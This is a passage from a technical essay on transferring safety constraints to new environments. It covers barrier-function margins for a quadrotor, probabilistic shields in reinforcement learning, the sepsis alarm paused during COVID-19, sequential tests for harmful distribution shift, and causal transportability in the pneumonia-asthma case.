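c_V · s · φ′(s) ≥ c_b · φ(s) + r(s)

Suppose r = 0 and the margin has the form φ(s) = k·sᵖ. Then s · φ′(s) equals p · φ(s), and the condition reduces to p ≥ c_b/c_V. The margin shrinks p times as fast as the mismatch, so it must shrink at least as fast as the rule lets the vehicle approach the obstacle. With c_b = 1 and c_V = 0.5 per second, p must be at least 2. At p = 2, the mismatch halves in about 1.4 seconds, and in that time both the margin and the point's barrier can fall to a quarter of their starting values.

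A large enough p satisfies the condition however slow the tracking is, but the condition controls only how the margin changes. The margin must also be big enough to cover the distance between the quadrotor and its witness. Suppose V is the squared position error and b₁ is the distance to the obstacle in meters. At V = 0.04, the quadrotor may be 0.2 m from its witness, but a margin of V² is only 0.0016 m, so the quadrotor could hit the obstacle while the witness is safe. The margin must be at least √V to cover the error. For small V, this rules out any p above ½, so c_V must be at least twice c_b. Because the tracking error shrinks at half the rate of its square, it must shrink at least as fast as the barrier may fall. Bousias and colleagues' theorem doesn't include this requirement.

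If the dynamics still differ by an amount proportional to the mismatch s, r(s) = c_r · s, a margin proportional to s works only when c_V > c_b, and its coefficient is c_r/(c_V − c_b). A rule that allows a faster approach (a larger c_b) can therefore need a far larger margin. With c_V = 1 and c_r = 0.1, the coefficient is 0.2 at c_b = 0.5 and 10 at c_b = 0.99.

### The simulated flight

Bousias and colleagues tested the method on a simulated quadrotor flying to a target among fixed spherical obstacles. A planner found a collision-free path, but the path cut through some obstacles once it was smoothed into a trajectory a quadrotor can fly. With the safety filter on, the quadrotor left this trajectory near the obstacles and stayed close to it elsewhere. Its distance to the nearest obstacle remained positive throughout.

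However, the flight didn't test the margin. The best match for a quadrotor is a point with the same position and velocity, so V and φ are always 0 at the witness. Bousias and colleagues credit the margin with the extra clearance in their results, but that clearance can come only from the enlarged obstacle radii they used. The test covered one scene and included no wind, hardware or competing method.

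The proof also has a gap. It assumes that *every* input satisfies the condition, but a control barrier function guarantees only that *some* input does. This matters for the quadrotor because only thrust appears in the filter's constraint, and the filter leaves the turning forces as the original controller set them. Suppose a level quadrotor flies straight at an obstacle at its own height. Its thrust points straight up, so no amount of thrust slows its approach. If the obstacle has a radius of 1 m and its center is 3 m away, and the experiment's barrier is used with its first gain set to 1, the score reaches zero at a speed of 1.33 m/s. The score is then falling whatever the thrust, so the filter has no valid input. The quadrotor would have to tilt earlier, which the filter can't make it do.

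### Which system has to follow the other

In the example of the two roads, safety depends on whether the wet-road car can copy the braking that the dry-road rule relies on. It can't, so the rule is unsafe in the rain. But the dry-road car can copy any braking that is possible on the wet road. If it takes the place of the point, the match is perfect, V and the margin are zero, and the unsafe rule carries over unchanged.

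This kind of one-directional match is called a simulation relation, in which one system can track every relevant behavior of another. When the rule is a controller's safe response, the target has to track the source. Bisimulation requires the match in both directions, and the wet-road car can't brake as hard as the dry-road car. It would therefore also reject moving the rule from the wet road to the dry one, which is safe but wastes road space.

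In *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021) compute a safe velocity from a simple model and have the robot's own controller follow it. They prove that the robot stays safe if its velocity error shrinks faster than the barrier is allowed to fall and it starts far enough from the obstacle, given its initial velocity error. In their simulation of a point that must accelerate to change speed, letting the barrier fall at a rate of 0.1 or 0.2 per second was safe, but 0.5 and 1 led to collisions. The controller's tracking rate, at which the error should shrink, was 1 per second, so 0.5 should have been slow enough. The collisions probably happened because the controller didn't anticipate changes in the commanded velocity. For such controllers, the proof allows small violations.

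With an approach rate of 0.2, the same kind of barrier also kept a real racing drone and a four-legged robot clear of obstacles, although the two move very differently. Molnar and colleagues did not tune the drone's rate for performance and note that a higher rate might have been less conservative.

*Safety-Critical Controller Synthesis with Reduced-Order Models* (Cohen, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to a wider class of machines and allowed for errors that never quite disappear. With such errors, the guarantee covers a slightly larger region than the intended safe set. A simulated quadrotor violated the constraint at an approach rate of 2 but not at 1 or 0.5. A real hopping robot avoided obstacles at 0.4, even with joystick commands that didn't account for them. If engineers don't know how well a machine tracks commands, Cohen and colleagues suggest starting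 with a very low rate and raising it until performance is adequate. This is practical, but a series of safe runs doesn't show how close the rate is to the limit.

These proofs require the tracking measure to shrink steadily, apart from any allowance for disturbances. *Safety-Critical Control via Recurrent Tracking Functions* (Liu and Mallada, 2025) relaxes this requirement and lets the error grow for a while if it recovers within a fixed time. The paper supports the idea with a proof and a small numerical experiment.

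### The cost of a wide margin

*Controller Synthesis for Safety and Reachability via Approximate Bisimulation* (Girard, 2010) shrinks the safe set by a fixed amount to allow for an imperfect model. The paper presents its method as the first designed for safety control with approximate bisimulation, a two-way match between systems that tolerates small differences. Girard replaces a continuous system with a finite model whose outputs always stay within ε of the real system's. A computer then finds a controller that keeps the model inside a safe set shrunk by ε on every side. The real system, using the same actions, stays inside the original safe set.

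The safety proof needs the model and the real system to match in only one direction. Every action the controller allows in the model must be available in the real system, and the model must be able to match whatever the real system does next. Girard uses the other direction to show that the controller isn't needlessly strict, because it permits at least everything the most permissive controller would permit for a safe set shrunk by 2ε.

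Girard's example is a converter, a circuit that changes a voltage by switching between two modes. Its two state variables had to stay inside a square 0.5 wide. With ε = 0.05, the controller had to keep the model inside a square 0.4 wide, which has 64% of the original area. At ε = 0.2 only 4% would remain, and above 0.25 there would be no safe set. The loss is greater in higher dimensions, and cutting each side of a twelve-dimensional box by the same fifth leaves only about 7% of its volume.

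When the safe set is empty, a better model with a smaller ε might still yield a usable controller, so an empty set doesn't mean that the target environment is too dangerous to operate in. Girard's method can make ε as small as desired, but only for systems in which trajectories from different starting points converge. A finer model also has more states, and the converter's model already had 169,744 inside the smaller square.

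### Learning the dynamics of the target

When nobody has a model of the target environment or a bound on the tracking error, engineers can estimate the dynamics from data and build a shield, which blocks actions that are too risky. The safety filter above does the same for continuous motion.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) design a shield that accounts for every model consistent with the data. They try each action in each state many times in a simulator and calculate an interval for every transition probability. The shield permits a policy only if it meets the safety requirement under the worst probabilities in these intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits is safe. They also prove that, under further assumptions, the best permitted policy gets nearly as much reward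 as the best safe one, and that the gap shrinks with more data.

The researchers required 95% confidence that all the intervals were correct and took between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. In games and control tasks, the robust shields met the required safety level wherever they could be built. Shields based on a single best estimate often fell short when data were limited, even though their agents earned high rewards. But with too few samples, the intervals were so wide that no robust shield could meet the requirement. This is the same problem as Girard's empty square, and here more data can solve it.

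Rare harms again take many samples to rule out, and here the 5% chance of error has to cover every transition. Suppose it is split evenly over 1,000 possible transitions. If an action never leads to a fall in 1,000 trials, the interval still allows a fall probability of up to about 1.1%. After 20,000 trials without a fall, it allows up to about 0.05%. To exclude a transition, the researchers must either know which transitions are possible or assume a minimum probability for each one, and the guarantee would not cover an accident rarer than that minimum. The samples also have to come from the target environment, because 95% confidence about the dry road does not carry over to the wet one.

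Collecting these samples can be dangerous without a simulator. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates the shield while the agent learns. The method assumes that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities aren't. In the standard setup, the shield estimates each action's risk over the next 100 steps and blocks actions above 5%. If every action exceeds that limit, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. The shield is recalculated every 1,000 episodes.

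A cautious shield can also keep a constraint that is wrong. If it blocks an action because there are few data about it, the agent never collects the data needed to show that the action is safe, so further training won't correct the mistake. Brorholt and colleagues avoid this by having the agent choose at random from all actions, including blocked ones, in 5% of steps. When they restricted these choices to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. Because the agent sometimes tries blocked actions, the shield can't guarantee safety during training. The standard estimation method also has no guarantee for a finite amount of data, although one of the alternatives does.

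In the two most dangerous environments, the final policy was still much safer with a shield than without one. In "crossroads", where the more rewarding of two roads is risky, it was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes without a shield and in none with the standard shield. In "gravity", where the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, the rate fell from 99.2% to about 4%. In a simulation of aircraft avoiding each other, however, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3% of episodes. The shield mostly used its fallback rule there because it seldom found an action below the 5% limit.

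The lookahead made a large difference. The table gives the reward and the share of unsafe episodes for the final policy, averaged over 100 repetitions.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 19.36 / 13.2% |
| 100 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 8.27 / 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0.0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

A shield with only 50 steps of lookahead was useless at the crossroads, where each road takes 100 steps. In the gravity environment, each increase in lookahead improved safety but reduced the reward, and raising it from 100 to 200 steps eliminated most of the remaining reward.

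These shields adapt to new data, but Brorholt and colleagues assume that the environment stays the same, and their algorithm keeps every observation. Suppose an action leads to a crash 1% of the time on a dry road and 20% of the time on a wet one. After 900 dry trials and 100 wet ones, the average crash rate is 2.9%. A shield that relied on this average and had a 5% limit would still allow the action on the wet road, where the risk is four times that limit.

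## A hospital sepsis alarm during COVID-19 and the detection of harmful change

The shield in the last example goes wrong because a much longer record from the dry road outweighs a few wet-road trials. Someone has to notice that the environment has changed. In the spring of 2020, nurses at the University of Michigan's hospital noticed such a change in the conditions under which a sepsis alarm, used by hundreds of US hospitals, was operating.

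The alarm warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into a widely used medical-records system, gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant to be the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. The hospital alerted staff at a score of 6, according to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. The rule that staff should check any patient who scored 6 or more was an inherited constraint, because the developers had fitted the model to patients from before the pandemic.

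In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, its committee for clinical AI had the sepsis alerts switched off because nurses reported more than they could handle. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributes the decision to spurious alerts. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial sepsis, but it became less reliable because COVID-19 patients had fevers too.

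In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts in four health systems. They used a threshold of 6 and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
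| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Part of the increase has a harmless explanation. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were gone. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the rate only to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker or whose data merely resembled those of sepsis patients. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so their counts don't distinguish between these two explanations.

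It is therefore unclear whether Michigan was wrong to drop a constraint that still protected patients. Several facts suggest the pause was sensible. Hospitals had built their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert could lead to the wrong treatment. The nurses were also overstretched, so each needless alert did more harm and the alarm had to be more useful to justify keeping it. And the alarm had never been very good. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a validation at a large academic center in which the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and still raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalizations. However, the committee's chair, Karandeep Singh, co-wrote both the letter and the alert study, so there is no fully independent account of the decision.

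After the pause, Michigan went back to using the original model's alerts, then moved to a new version in late 2024 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians describe such changes with two variables. X is the model's input, such as a patient's temperature, and Y is the fact it is meant to predict, such as whether the patient has sepsis. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have bacterial sepsis, and that 80% of those with sepsis and 10% of the rest have a fever. Then 135 patients have a fever and 40 of them have sepsis, so a patient with a fever has about a 30% chance of sepsis.

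In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. For example, the hospital admits more patients with fevers, but each of them still has a 30% chance of sepsis. An alarm triggered by fever goes off more often, but the same proportion of its alerts are correct.

In a label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. If sepsis becomes twice as common but causes fever as often as before, 80 of the 170 patients with a fever (47%) have sepsis, so each alert is now more likely to be correct.

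In a concept shift, P(Y | X) changes. If a virus gives a fever to 40% of the patients without sepsis, then only 40 of the 420 patients with a fever, just under 10%, have sepsis. The categories overlap, because the label shift above also changed the probability that a patient with a fever has sepsis.

The pandemic changed what a fever indicated, so it was a concept shift rather than a covariate shift. It was probably not a pure label shift either, because the virus also gave fevers to patients without sepsis. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) notes that both the frequency of a disease and its symptoms can change in an epidemic, which breaks the assumptions behind both covariate shift and label shift. It also notes that nobody can verify those assumptions from the data a deployed model receives.

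Finlayson and colleagues note that changes in technology or behavior can also cause a shift, even without a new disease. A more sensitive blood test, for example, alters what a detectable result means. In an example of changed behavior, recorded diagnoses of sepsis rose when hospitals' payments for sepsis differed from those for other causes of death.

Such changes can also build up too slowly to prompt complaints like those of the Michigan nurses in any single week. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 on patients from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89.

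### Harmless change and invisible harm

The simplest monitor compares new inputs with old ones and sounds an alarm at any difference. It makes errors in both directions.

Some large differences are harmless. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's examples, the share of cases in one of two classes falls from 70% to 30%. The classes are far apart, so the best rule for the old data still works, and its error rate rises only from about 2% to 3%. A test for any difference would easily detect this change, but the change would not be a good reason to retire the model.

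People also can't reliably tell by eye which changes matter. The researchers fed distorted images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones, and tested whether its error rate had risen by 10 percentage points. Moving the digit within the image looks like the mildest distortion to a person, but it was consistently harmful, while blurring the digit or drawing a zigzag over it was not.

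The opposite error occurs when the inputs stay the same but their meaning changes. Suppose 135 of 1,000 patients have a fever in both January and March, but 40 of those 135 have sepsis in January and only 13 in March. An alarm triggered by fever would then give 2.4 false alerts for every correct one in January and 9.4 in March. Comparing the two months' temperatures cannot reveal this change, however many patients are included.

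A monitor that receives the true diagnoses can still miss a harmful change if it compares new cases only with earlier ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas examined conformal test martingales, which keep a running score that grows when new cases look unlike earlier ones. They based the score on the model's errors and simulated a shift that doubles the error rate, from about 13% to 26%. When the shift was present from the first case, the score didn't grow, because every case resembled the ones before it. When 100 normal cases came first, a large fraction of runs still missed the shift. Slow harmless and harmful drifts produced similar scores. As a harmful environment persists, new cases differ less from earlier ones, which makes the harm harder for this kind of monitor to detect.

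### A tolerance and two confidence bounds

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore compare the model's current performance with its performance in the source environment. They call a shift harmful if it raises the model's risk by more than a tolerance that the user has set in advance. The risk is the average of some bounded loss, for example 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. With R_S for the risk in the source environment, R_T for the risk in the target and ε for the tolerance, a shift is harmful if

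R_T > R_S + ε

Neither risk is known exactly. The test uses a cautious upper bound U_S on the source risk, which comes from past cases, and a cautious lower bound L_t on the target risk, which it updates with each new labeled case. It sounds an alarm at the first moment t when

L_t > U_S + ε

The test uses a confidence sequence for L_t, a series of bounds wide enough that the chance of *any* of them ever being wrong stays below a chosen limit. An ordinary confidence bound would not work because the monitor checks after every patient. A 90% bound has a 10% chance of being wrong at one planned check, but repeated checks give it many chances to be wrong. In a simulation using ordinary bounds, with up to 1,000 observations and no change, the share of runs with at least one false alarm quickly passed 10%. Dividing the permitted error among many ordinary checks would also be valid, but the bounds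 would be wider than necessary because this method does not account for how much the checks have in common.

If the shift is harmless, a false alarm can occur only if U_S or one of the L_t is wrong. If the chance that U_S is wrong is at most δ_S, and the chance that at least one L_t is wrong is at most δ_T, then the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T, even if the monitor runs forever. With suitable bounds, this guarantee holds for any kind of shift, including a drift that never settles.

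### The test with a 6% source risk

Suppose a hospital checks its sepsis model against the records of 10,000 past patients and finds 600 errors, a rate of 6%. It sets a tolerance of 2 percentage points and accepts a 5% chance of ever having a false alarm, split equally between the two bounds. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard formula that assumes only that the loss is bounded, gives

U_S = 0.06 + √(ln(1/0.025) / (2 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.074

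Adding the tolerance puts the alarm line at about 9.4%, which the lower bound on the current risk must exceed to trigger the alarm. The table shows results for a steady error rate in the target environment, using a Hoeffding-type confidence sequence, one of several the paper describes.

| Patients checked since the start | Margin below the observed error rate | Observed error rate that sets off the alarm |
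|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1 points | 15.5% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 11.8% |
| 100,000 | 1.0 point | 10.3% |

If the true error rate doubles to 12%, the alarm typically sounds only after more than 8,000 patients. If it rises to 9%, the shift is harmful by the hospital's own definition, but the alarm will almost certainly never sound, because the lower bound on the error rate must reach 9.4%, which is above the true rate. Checking 100,000 past records instead of 10,000 would lower this threshold to 8.4%. Bounds that adapt to the actual variation in errors also help, because errors that occur 6% of the time vary much less than Hoeffding's inequality allows for. In the paper's simulations, these bounds detected harmful shifts with fewer cases.

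The choice of loss matters even more than the formula. In the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, only 3.3% of encounters met the criteria for sepsis. If a model that used to catch 60% of these cases stopped catching any, its overall error rate would rise by just under 2 percentage points. With a tolerance of 2 points, the alarm's complete failure would count as harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method lets a hospital give a missed case more weight than a needless alert. The hospital could also track the share of sepsis patients that the model misses and set a separate tolerance for that.

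When the environment keeps changing, the test tracks the average risk since monitoring began, so a long good record can hide a recent failure. Suppose the error rate is 6% for 10,000 patients and then jumps to 12%. The average passes 8% only after another 5,000 patients, even before allowing for the margins.

One remedy is to start a new test at every case and sound the alarm when any of the tests does, but false alarms then become certain in the long run. The theory guarantees an average of at least 1/δ cases before the first false alarm, which is only 20 cases at δ = 0.05, so δ has to be far smaller.

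Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, use a related method. They calculate one set of bounds forward from the start and another backward from the latest case, and declare a change when the two no longer overlap. The detection delay grows with the inverse square of the size of the change, so a rise half as large takes about four times as long to detect. In one simulated run, the average of a noisy signal rose by 0.4 standard deviations after 800 observations, and the alarm came at observation 1,264.

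### Monitoring with few labels or none

These tests require knowing whether each prediction was right. For cases where this is unknown, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use a second model to estimate the first model's error from the inputs alone. These estimates are usually inaccurate, so they use them only to sort cases into likely high and low errors. They use labeled source data to set the threshold and to measure how often a case flagged as high-error turns out to be fine. The monitor then tracks the share of flagged cases, subtracts the expected share of false flags, and applies the same kind of test as before.

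The researchers tested this method on data about house prices, bicycle rentals, credit and health. They trained models with some subgroups mostly or entirely left out, then gradually brought those subgroups back. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

A harder test used US census data. The researchers trained models to predict incomes in one state in 2014, then tested them on data from other states and later years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, on average 427 cases after the shift began, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 1% of the harmful shifts. Some of the shifts the method missed may have been slight, because the researchers counted any increase in error as harmful.

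The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that cases the second model flags but the first model gets right are no more common in the target environment than in the source. Nobody can check this without labels. A new group of patients who look difficult but are easy to diagnose would violate the assumption. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in realistic settings.

The guarantee doesn't cover missed shifts, which is the more serious problem for safety. In the January and March example, the second model receives the same 135 fevers in both months and flags the same patients, so it can't detect that 27 more of the alerts are false in March.

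A small number of true labels solves much of this problem. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have an auxiliary model guess the labels of many cases and use a few true labels to correct its bias:

estimated risk = average loss under guessed labels, on unlabeled cases + (average true loss − average loss under guessed labels), on labeled cases

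Suppose the guessed labels give an error rate of 10% on the unlabeled cases and 9% on the labeled ones. The true rate on the labeled cases is 13%, so the guesses there are 4 points too low. Adding those 4 points to the 10% gives a corrected estimate of 14% for the unlabeled cases. This estimate is right on average, however bad the auxiliary model is. A good auxiliary model makes the estimate less noisy, which allows an earlier alarm, but a poor one can delay the alarm because the corrected estimate has a wider possible range and so needs a wider margin.

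The experiments used one labeled and 15 unlabeled cases per step and allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a safety monitor. In the first experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs, and the true risk passed the limit at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for the test that used only the labeled cases. A method that used no labels did not raise an alarm in the period tested.

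In the second, a small language model began to receive harder questions at step 200, and its average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 using the labels alone. With a stronger auxiliary model, GPT-4.1, it came at about step 450. This gain is modest, because most of the delay remains. In runs without a harmful shift, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

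The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues describe as free of assumptions holds for any kind of shift and any auxiliary model, but it requires the labeled cases to be a fair sample of all current cases. If a hospital confirmed diagnoses only for patients who had set off an alert, the correction would not account for the patients the model had missed.

### Late labels and rare harms

True labels often arrive too late to help. Michigan went from its first COVID-19 patient to the pause in under a month. If confirming a diagnosis had taken 30 days, a test based on errors would have had no labels from the pandemic by then. Measuring the share of patients with an alert requires no labels, and in the 24 hospitals that share had risen from 9% to 15% after two weeks. A simple chart of it could have prompted someone to investigate, though it would not have shown whether the extra alerts were wrong. According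 to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), tests that remain valid under continuous monitoring offer a basis for judging whether evidence about a deployed system is still sufficient, but nobody had yet applied them to that task.

The labels can also change. Sepsis has several competing definitions, and a hospital that switches definitions changes its model's measured error rate even if the patients and the model stay the same.

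Rare harms are hard to monitor even with prompt and perfect labels. If each case has a probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, this chance has to be at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

Checking that the violation rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a violation. The University of Michigan's hospital recorded 32,642 encounters in the four months that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied, so the hospital would need nearly four months of fully labeled data. A single violation in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 cases. These figures apply to one check at a planned time, and a monitor that checks continuously needs more cases.

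A test with an absolute tolerance can miss a large increase in a rare harm. If a dangerous error goes from 1 in 10,000 cases to 1 in 100, it becomes 100 times as common, but the overall error rate rises by only about one percentage point, so the hospital with a 2-point tolerance would get no alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas also describe a test for relative increases, such as a doubling. This test suits rare harms better, but it still requires enough source data to show that the original rate was low.

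### Choosing a response to an alarm

An alarm shows that performance has fallen, but not which constraint to change. The Michigan committee could in principle have raised the score needed to trigger an alert, limited repeat alerts, retrained the model or given nurses a different procedure to follow after an alert. The right choice depends on why performance fell. Finlayson and colleagues recommend correcting the mapping if a software update has redefined a variable, and recalibrating the model if a disease has become more or less common. For unexpected events such as a pandemic, their options include temporarily deactivating the model.

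The same difficulty arises with language models, where there are even more possible causes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that drift can come from the prompts, the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, user feedback or the refusal policy. A rise in harmful answers might come from a new group of users or a faulty tool, and rewriting the refusal policy would not repair the tool.

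Sometimes a safeguard needs only a new threshold. For the new version of the sepsis model, Wong, Currey and colleagues calculated the score at which each health system would catch 60% of its sepsis cases. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, partly because each site had tuned the model to its own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, and a monitor that tracked misses would have sounded an alarm. It would have been a mistake to abandon the model then, because lowering the threshold to 14 would have let Michigan catch 60% of cases again.

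A hospital can also pause the alerts while the model keeps calculating scores. Finlayson and colleagues suggest running a model silently in a new setting before showing its output to clinicians, and the sites in the 2026 validation kept calculating the old model's scores in the background after switching to the new one. Staff could compare the scores from the pause with later diagnoses to help decide when to turn the alerts back on, and nurses would not have to answer alerts in the meantime.

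## A pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk

COVID-19 came from outside the hospital and changed what a fever indicated. A risk model can also cause such a change, because staff who act on its predictions may alter the care that made them accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. One method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

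Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because doctors usually sent them straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average.

The inherited constraint here is the doctors' practice of giving asthma patients with pneumonia intensive care. A hospital that let the model decide admissions would have wrongly ended this practice because the patients' death rates were low, when the practice was what had kept them low. The same mistake is possible with any constraint that works well, because the records then contain few examples of the harm it prevents.

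The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, they rated a patient who died as higher-risk than a patient who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They knew several ways to correct the asthma error in a neural network but couldn't inspect the network to find out what else it had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they too received aggressive treatment.

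This caution was probably justified. In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a readable model on 14,199 patients from the same project, of whom 10.86% had died. It again rated asthma as lowering the risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that these patients also received earlier and more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based method produced no rules about them.

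An expert can repair the readable model by deleting the asthma term or changing it so that asthma raises the risk, but whether the model needs repair depends on its use. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) considers the unrepaired model good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions, because insurers need to predict how many patients will die under the usual care, while doctors need to know what would happen if that care changed.

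### Predicting and intervening

A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, makes this difference precise. In the pneumonia case, asthma and the severity of the illness both affect the chance of death directly, and also indirectly by affecting whether the patient gets intensive care. None of the 46 features in the 2015 dataset records treatment, so the model could learn only the direct and indirect effects combined.

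Suppose that half of a hospital's asthma patients have severe pneumonia and half have a mild case, with these invented death rates:

| | Intensive care | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | 40% |
| Mild | 2% | 4% |

Doctors send all the severe cases and four fifths of the mild ones to intensive care. Of the asthma patients, 6.2% die, well below the project's average of 10.86%. In the records, 6.4% of those in intensive care die but only 4% of those at home, so intensive care looks harmful. If the hospital sent all the asthma patients home, 22% would die.

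Causal researchers write the 4% as P(death | home) and the 22% as P(death | do(home)). The do-operator stands for an intervention. It removes whatever normally determines the treatment, sets the treatment to a fixed value and leaves every other mechanism as it was. The two quantities use the same death rates with different weights:

P(death | home) = Σ P(death | home, severity) · P(severity | home)

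P(death | do(home)) = Σ P(death | home, severity) · P(severity)

da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the same pair of formulas for an agent's reward when a hidden factor influences both the action and the result. An agent that learns from records of other people's decisions gets the first quantity but needs the second to choose its own actions.

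The hospital can't get the 22% from its records, because they include no severe asthma patients who were sent home, and more records collected under the same practice wouldn't include any either. Sending some of these patients home as an experiment would usually be unethical. The hospital therefore has to rely on medical knowledge to see that the constraint is necessary.

### Reweighting what carries over

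Suppose another hospital wants to know how many of its asthma patients would die in intensive care. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) study transportability, the question of when researchers can transfer an experimental result to a population they can only observe.

Their main tool is the selection diagram, a causal graph with an extra node pointing to each variable whose mechanism or unmeasured influences may differ between the two populations. Variables without such a node are assumed to work the same way in both.

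If the hospitals differ only in how many patients are severely ill, the extra node points to severity. The death rates for severe and mild cases then carry over, and the new hospital needs only to reweight them. With an asterisk for the target environment,

P*(death | do(intensive care)) = Σ P(death | do(intensive care), severity) · P*(severity)

With equal numbers of severe and mild cases, the death rate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%. If 80% of the cases are severe, it is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. A monitor with a tolerance of 2 percentage points might eventually raise an alarm over this difference, although intensive care works exactly as well as before. At the new hospital, 32.8% of patients would die if they stayed at home, so intensive care prevents 24.4 deaths per 100 patients, compared with 16 at the old hospital.

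The right formula depends on why the populations differ. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York. The effect depends on age, but the researchers have measured only language skills, which are related to age. If New Yorkers are older, the prediction has to account for the age difference. If they are the same age but learn languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies unchanged. The measured data can be identical in both cases, so the researchers need outside knowledge to choose the right formula.

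The same problem would arise if the hospitals recorded a blood test instead of severity. Suppose the new hospital's test is more sensitive, so 80% of its patients have a high score although only 50% are severely ill. Reweighting by the score would predict a death rate of 8.4%, when the true rate is 6%.

Some constraints protect only through an intermediate step, as when an alert helps only if a nurse responds. Suppose 10% of patients with an alert die if a nurse responds and 20% die if nobody does. At a hospital where nurses respond to 90% of alerts, 11% of these patients die. At a second hospital, where nurses respond to only half, 15% die. Pearl and Bareinboim derive a formula for such cases too. It combines the first hospital's death rates, with and without a response, and the second hospital's response rate. The second hospital can simply observe that rate as long as no hidden factor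 affects both the alerts and the responses.

### When no formula exists

Reweighting is impossible if the mechanism that produces the harm may differ in the target environment and nobody has measured it there. Suppose the new hospital's intensive care unit has older ventilators and has not yet treated any pneumonia patients with asthma. Its death rate for severe cases might be 10% or 30%, and the available data fit both figures. The overall death rate would be 8.4% in the first case and 24.4% in the second.

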